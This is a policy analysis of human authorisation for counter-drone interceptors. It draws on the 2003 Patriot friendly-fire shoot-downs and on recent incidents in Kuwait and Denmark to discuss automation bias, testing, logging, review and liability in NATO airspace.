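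An interceptor in the invented strip would easily meet some of these limits, because it attacks objects and the order confines it to one area for one night. But the Red Cross would restrict autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians are present, and people live throughout the strip. A strict reading of that limit would rule out human-supervised mode there. Human-authorised mode would largely avoid the problem, because a person selects the target.

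The talks were part of the seventh review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of the three could block that approach. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's objections over procedure also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled earlier that week.

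The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Both judgements are fair, since the experts have to produce a text but no state has promised to be bound by it.

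NATO members disagree on whether to negotiate a treaty. Belgium was among seven countries that formally proposed negotiations, while the United States, which supplies the alliance's best-known interceptor, opposed them. Any future protocol would apply mainly to armed conflict, as the convention does, so it would not govern a peacetime shoot-down over Romania unless states gave it a wider scope. It could still affect one indirectly, because armies buy the same interceptors for peace and war. If a protocol required a working recall function, a crew defending the town in peacetime would have it too.

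## How authorisation fails, and how to check that it works

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile crews shot down two allied aircraft and killed all three people on board. Computers had classified both aircraft as missiles, and the people supervising the computers did not catch the mistake. A crew that approves targets for an interceptor drone could fail in the same way.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

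At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado at about 5,500 metres as the jet descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, its main task was to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

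The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, reports that a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew sent the track an identification signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired under the self-defence rules then in force. FlightGlobal adds that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

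Under those rules, the computer's label was almost the same as permission to fire, because a crew defending itself did not need anyone's approval. The computer labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile because the aircraft's descent matched a stored flight profile and the aircraft did not answer. The profile was very broad because it covered such missiles from all over the world. The board of inquiry thought it should have matched the threat from Iraq much more closely.

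The Tornado's encrypted identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not accounted for the Patriot positions. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes this as a "swiss-cheese" effect, in which several weaknesses combine to cause an accident.

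The board found that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was changing and the computer would have reclassified it. But the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board criticised the training for concentrating on generic threats instead of false alarms. FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained and the board describes them as fully trained, which may both be true.

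US Central Command found no negligence by the crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and the British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules. The rules therefore had to change, because stricter obedience to them would not have protected the next aircraft.

### The F/A-18 ten days later

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Two batteries had misidentified his jet as an incoming Iraqi missile, and soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The published summary of the investigation does not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet or which procedures the soldiers broke, so it remains unclear what was on their screens, how long they had to decide and which order they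 were following. The Defense Science Board's full report may include these details, but it is classified.

The board's public summary indicates that the system had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would therefore not have been enough to save White, even if the army had introduced them within ten days of losing the Tornado.

The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not the war its crews were fighting. Over 30 days, the crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If a computer mislabelled one in 10,000 of those sorties as a missile, it would produce about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. Operators would have good reason to doubt each missile warning, even though the computer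 identified almost every aircraft correctly.

An army briefing acknowledged that exercises had already shown that Patriot positively identified too few aircraft (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). The briefing recommended operating Patriot manually and making "every effort" to avoid autonomous fire units. The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

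### Recent cases in Kuwait and Denmark

Friendly fire destroyed three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait during the 2026 war with Iran, according to Congressional Research Service data reported in Valduga's (2026) *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*. One of the pilots ejected, and about a month later a missile brought him down over Iran, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*. Neither account explains the decision behind the friendly fire.

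The opposite mistake also cost lives in Kuwait. On 1 March, an Iranian drone that radar had not detected killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba. They had heard an "all clear" about 20 minutes earlier and taken off their protective gear, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). A force that judged its crews only by how often they fired at the wrong aircraft would miss failures like this one.

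A Danish case is closer to the peacetime problem in NATO airspace. On 28 September 2025, soldiers fired 43 rifle shots at a suspected drone over the Borris training area on the duty officer's order. In its own account, *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), the Danish defence command (Forsvarskommandoen) reports that someone saw an object at about 20:05 and that a flight-tracking service showed an airliner. Ten minutes later, people around the camp saw an object that several of them put at a height of 150 to 200 metres. The soldiers fired at about 20:20. The command found no relevant flights at that time and judged it unlikely that the soldiers had fired at a crewed aircraft.

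The army published the wrong time for the shooting in November 2025. The Danish broadcaster TV2 found a message that contradicted it, which sUAS News quotes in the headline of *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026). On 1 October 2026 the head of the army, Major General Peter Boysen, said that the soldiers had fired between 20:06 and 20:08. A Norwegian airliner was passing over the range at 2,100 metres at the time, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026). Investigators worked out the new time from a soldier's video and a phone company's record of a call. The army had made the same estimate before it published the wrong time, and it has not explained in its new account why it changed the estimate.

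Boysen acknowledged that the army had given "wrong information" (Lassen, 2026, *Forsvaret indrømmer*), but he did not accept that the soldiers had fired at the airliner. They insist that they fired at drones in a completely different direction. Their ammunition could reach a height of about 1,900 metres and the airliner came no closer than about 2,700 metres, so they could not have hit it. These figures do not show what they were aiming at.

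The correction also undermines other parts of the account. If the first sighting was at 20:05 and the shooting was over by 20:08, there could not have been a second sighting ten minutes later, and the soldiers could not have watched their target for five minutes, as they reportedly did. Witnesses also said the object filled most or all of a rifle sight. If the sight had a seven-degree field of view, an object filling it at 175 metres would be about 21 metres across, while an airliner with a 36-metre wingspan at 2,700 metres would fill only about a ninth of its width. The description fits neither a small drone nor the airliner, so it is weak evidence for either.

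Denmark has confirmed that for about eleven months its official account relied on the wrong time to rule out a mistake, but it has not confirmed that its soldiers fired at the wrong target.

### Why people approve a wrong recommendation

If an interceptor's software is right in 199 of every 200 recommendations and an operator receives 100 a year, she will see a wrong one about once every two years. The rest of the time, agreeing is correct and doing it quickly saves time, so she can start approving out of habit without ever deciding to stop checking.

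She may also lose the skill she needs to disagree with the software. If it sorts the tracks every night, she gets little practice in telling a drone from a light aircraft by its path and speed. When the software is wrong, she has to do a task she has not done alone for months. Crews should regularly work through recorded tracks with the software's labels switched off.

A display can also hide uncertainty. Patriot's control station showed the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. If an icon looks the same whether the evidence is strong or weak, the operator cannot tell when to be careful. In the Tornado case, "no reply" could have meant an enemy missile, a broken transponder or a Patriot battery without the right codes. An interceptor's display should distinguish a check that found nothing from one the system could not perform, and list the evidence for and against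 each label.

The wording of reports can have a similar effect. Between 22 September and 6 October 2025, Danish units sent in nearly 200 reports of objects in the air. At first the forms had the heading "drone incident", even when nobody had established that the object was a drone. On 29 September, the military changed the heading to "report of air observation". A duty officer who reads "drone incident" 50 times may conclude that there are many drones, even though all 50 sightings are uncertain.

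Responding to a drone report can cause new false sightings. At Copenhagen Airport, a police helicopter went up to look for reported drones, and a worker mistook it for another drone, according to sUAS News' *The Drone That Wasn’t* (2026). An interceptor could cause the same confusion, so before launch the operations centre should mark it as friendly on every screen and tell observers on the ground to expect it.

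The Patriot inquiries describe over-trust but do not measure it. A force could measure it with a simple experiment before fielding an interceptor. Suppose 40 operators each assess 40 recorded tracks, ten of which the software has wrongly labelled hostile. Half of the operators see the label at once, and the other half must record their own judgement first. If the first group approves 60 of its 200 wrong labels and the second approves 30, their error rates are 30 and 15 per cent.

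If every answer were independent, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about eight percentage points. The real margin is wider because one careless operator may make the same mistake several times. The force should also measure how long each group takes and how many real drones it rejects, since recording a judgement first could be too slow against a fast drone.

### Checks before fielding

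Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. To review an interceptor drone, lawyers need to know who or what selects the target, how often the software is wrong, and when a person can still stop the attack. The Pentagon's ten-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons is realistic only if engineers have already answered these questions.

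The review should also cover peacetime use under national law and human rights law. A classification rule that is acceptable during a mass missile attack may be unlawful over a town where light aircraft fly. The lawyers should approve a particular software version for particular conditions, and review any update that changes how the software classifies objects.

The tests should include what a crew is most likely to confuse with a hostile drone. At least one of the Danish reports may have described a glider. Friendly drones are easy to leave out because every drone on a test range is usually a target. In early 2024, a German frigate fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 drone in the Red Sea, and both missed (Sprenger, 2024, *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*).

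| Check | How to test it | Result that should delay fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | Replay radar tracks and images of flocks and large single birds | The crew often launches at birds |
| Light aircraft and helicopters | Fly them at 130 to 240 km/h, some without a transponder signal, with weapons disconnected | The crew approves an attack on any of them |
| Friendly drones | Mix them with target drones of similar size and speed | The crew approves an attack because the object is a drone |
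| Abort | Send recalls ever closer to the commit point, from behind and head-on | The interceptor continues after a recall that arrived in time |
| Lost link | Jam the link before and after the interceptor locks on | The interceptor does something that the order does not allow |
| Refusal | Give the crew a convincing label but a reason not to fire | The crew launches |

A few successful trials prove little about rare failures. If 20 recalls in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The tester needs 59 successes in a row to show that the rate is below 5 per cent, and about 300 to show that it is below 1 per cent.

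The same arithmetic applies to crewed aircraft. In the hypothetical border region, ten crewed aircraft a year fly through the closed airspace without working transponders. If weapon crews wrongly approved attacks on 1 per cent of them, they would make one such mistake every ten years on average. Reducing that to one every hundred years would require an error rate of 0.1 per cent, which would take about 3,000 error-free trials to demonstrate. Most trials would have to use recordings or a simulator, and these trials are valid only if the images are as poor as those crews see on a bad night.

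The best remedy for approval by habit is to run drills in which the right answer is not to fire. The reason should vary. In one drill, the order may have lapsed at 06:00 while the crew was busy. In another, the software may label a track hostile where the rescue service has just reported a helicopter. If nine of every ten drill tracks are hostile, an operator who approves everything scores 90 per cent, so instructors should score wrong approvals and missed drones separately. Counting both also prevents crews from learning that refusal is always the safe answer.

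### What NATO's 2026 exercises measured

About 300 people took part in NATO's counter-drone Technical Interoperability Exercise in the Netherlands from 11 to 22 May 2026, which tested more than 60 commercial systems and 40 command-and-control applications. In *Allies and industry test the latest counter-drone technology during NATO exercise* (2026), NCIA, the NATO agency that organised the exercise, lists the main criteria as track stability, the connection between sensors and control systems, identification performance, and the effectiveness of the engagement chain against typical drone threats.

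Track stability matters for human control because each approval covers one numbered track. Identification performance may include false alarms, but NCIA does not define the term. The last criterion measures success against drones that crews should attack. The list does not mention crewed aircraft, refused recommendations, recalls or how long a person had to decide. NCIA published the list before the exercise ended and gave no results.

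The month before, Romania hosted Crucible 1-26 at the Capu Midia range on the Black Sea, with around 500 personnel and some 215 technical systems. JATEC, a joint NATO-Ukraine training centre, describes it in *Layered Counter-UAS Initiative (LCI-X) is Building NATO’s Approach to a Fast-Moving Threat* (2026) as the first event in a NATO series that examines how allies share information and make decisions, as well as how their equipment works together. JATEC says the tests used current drone tactics, but it does not name a measure for telling good decisions from bad ones.

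These exercises were designed largely to test whether equipment from different countries can work together, which matters because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked such connections. But systems that proved interoperable in the Netherlands became eligible for Baltic Trust 26, a more operational exercise planned for Latvia in August. Under the published criteria, a system could qualify because it connected well, even if its operators approved whatever it recommended.

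NATO could fill this gap cheaply. The organisers could disconnect all weapons, send a light aircraft and an allied drone through the range without telling the crews, and count the wrong approvals and late recalls. They could publish the totals without naming the systems or revealing how they work.

### What the log must hold

The Danish army had to use a video and a phone record to work out when its soldiers fired. An interceptor's control station can record the time of firing automatically if designers decide in advance what investigators will need.

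| Record | What it lets investigators establish |
|---|---|
| One synchronised clock for the radar, radio, control station and interceptor | What else was in the air when the crew fired |
| Sensor data and a recording of the screen | What the operator could have known, and what she saw |
| Every label, with its evidence and later changes | Why the track became a target |
| Versions of the order, zone file and software | Which limits applied |
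| Each approval, refusal and recall, with the person's role | Who decided, and how quickly |
| Link status and commit point | Whether anyone could still have stopped the attack |
| Positions of the hit or miss and of the wreckage | Where to search and who may need compensation |

The log should include both the sensor data and the screen recording, because the radar may have detected a second aircraft that the display did not show, in which case the operator did not ignore it. It should also include recommendations the operator refused and attacks she called off, since these show whether the safeguards work. The station should immediately send a copy to a separate archive so that neither the crew nor the manufacturer can change the only record.

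### Who reviews an engagement

The crew's own headquarters should start the review within hours by securing the data, which may otherwise soon be lost, and comparing the time of the shot with civil flight records. The Defense Science Board noted that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the 2003 incidents. If a mistake seems possible, a commander should be able to suspend that software version or tighten the order the same day.

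Investigators who do not report to the authorising commander should then take over. In the Borris case, the Danish defence command assessed the actions of its own forces, and journalists raised the doubts that led to the correction. Independent investigators could have made the same mistake, but they would have had less reason to accept a time that cleared the soldiers. Independent investigators should also review near misses and a random sample of refusals.

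The country that suffered the loss should have access as well. The RAF board worked in parallel with US Army investigators, who shared information openly. It had access to the Tornado's data recorder and to witness statements from both countries. The board said in its summary that it could not have gained such an accurate picture without American help.

Full inquiries are slow. The Tornado inquiry took 12 months, according to the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* from the British parliament. Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the US military took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18 because the head of Central Command had asked for a review of them. The two shoot-downs were only ten days apart, so other crews needed a warning long before anyone could write a final report.

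Governments can publish some facts early without giving away secrets. Six days after a NATO fighter shot down a drone over Latvia on 14 August 2026, the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *The drone shot down in Balvi Municipality* (2026) confirmed that the drone was Ukrainian and had come from Belarus. It withheld the drone's model to protect Ukraine's operations. By contrast, the US Army's report on Port Shuaiba is nearly 400 pages long, with more than 50 pages blanked out. It offers little on how to prevent another such attack.

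### Signs that approval is only formal

An operator who never refuses may be working with excellent software, or she may have stopped checking. The reviewer needs to know how many refusals to expect. Suppose drills show that a careful operator should refuse 5 per cent of recommendations. She would still have a 36 per cent chance of approving the next 20, but only about a 1 per cent chance of approving the next 90, so 90 approvals in a row would be a good reason to look at an operator's work.

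Live engagements will not supply enough cases, because the 14 shoot-downs in NATO airspace since September 2025 are spread over several countries and many crews. Reviewers will therefore have to rely mainly on drills that use the same screens and log as live engagements, with the launcher disconnected.

Short decision times are another warning sign. If tests show that a practised operator needs eight seconds to read the track's history and examine the image, an approval after two seconds probably means that she did neither. But she may have been studying the track for a minute before the approval request appeared. The log should therefore record when each piece of evidence appeared on her screen.

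Reviewers can also compare how long an operator takes to decide on clear and unclear targets. A careful operator should take longer over a blurred image or a track that the radar has lost and found again. If she approves clear and unclear targets alike in three seconds, the quality of the evidence is probably not affecting her decision. Reviewers should then look at her workload and the pressure from her superiors before they blame her. An operator facing twenty drones may have had only three seconds for each, and one whose commander criticised her last refusal may approve to avoid more criticism.

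### Who answers for an error

Several countries can take part in a single shot. The jet that shot down a drone over Estonia on 19 May 2026 was Romanian but flew from Lithuania on a NATO mission (Defense News, *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone over Estonia*, 2026). Latvia had sent Estonia advance information about the drone (Pala and Bir, *NATO confirms Romanian fighter jet shot down drone over Estonian airspace*, 2026). If the jet had shot down a light aircraft instead, NATO and investigators in at least four countries would have had questions to ask.

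Criminal responsibility belongs to individuals. The NATO Status of Forces Agreement normally gives the country that sent the troops the first right to prosecute them for acts on duty. A Romanian pilot would therefore answer mainly to Romanian authorities. A NATO commander is also an officer of a member state and remains subject to that state's law, since NATO has no criminal court.

Compensation works differently, because the victim's family should not have to prove which country made the mistake. Under the same agreement, the host country handles the claim and the governments then divide the cost, so the family can be paid while investigators are still arguing about the cause.

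Neither process necessarily corrects the fault. In the Tornado case, the land commander had operational command of the Patriot batteries, while the air operations centre had tactical control of all air defence. The board found contributory factors ranging from classification criteria and training to aircraft routes and the Tornado's own equipment, so no single headquarters could have fixed them all. Governments should decide before a deployment who must explain and correct each kind of error.

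| Error | Who should answer for it first |
|---|---|
| The order covered aircraft that it should have excluded | The commander who issued it |
| The operations centre labelled a civil aircraft hostile | The duty officer and the headquarters that runs the centre |
| The host country failed to pass on a flight clearance | The host's military or civil aviation authority |
| The crew ignored a recall or skipped a required check | The crew and the country that trained them |
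| The interceptor followed a different object from the approved one | The manufacturer and the authority that accepted the weapon |
| A national caveat did not reach the centre | The country that imposed it |

More than one row may apply, and the last person to act should not take the blame for other people's errors. Dennis White, the F/A-18 pilot's father and a former combat pilot, told the *Washington Post* that he did not hold the "young men" who shot down his son responsible. An operator should answer for a decision to the extent that she had the information, the time and the freedom to refuse. If she had two seconds and a misleading icon, most of the responsibility lies with those who designed and approved that arrangement.

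The countries involved also have to agree, before the crew arrives, on which rules apply. When Denmark asked allies for help against suspected drones in September 2025, it wrote that the NATO Status of Forces Agreement covered the activity, and some of the contributing countries assumed the same. The defence command later noted that the agreement does not normally apply to military activities under Danish national control. If an allied crew had damaged a house, the two governments might have had to settle afterwards who was liable.
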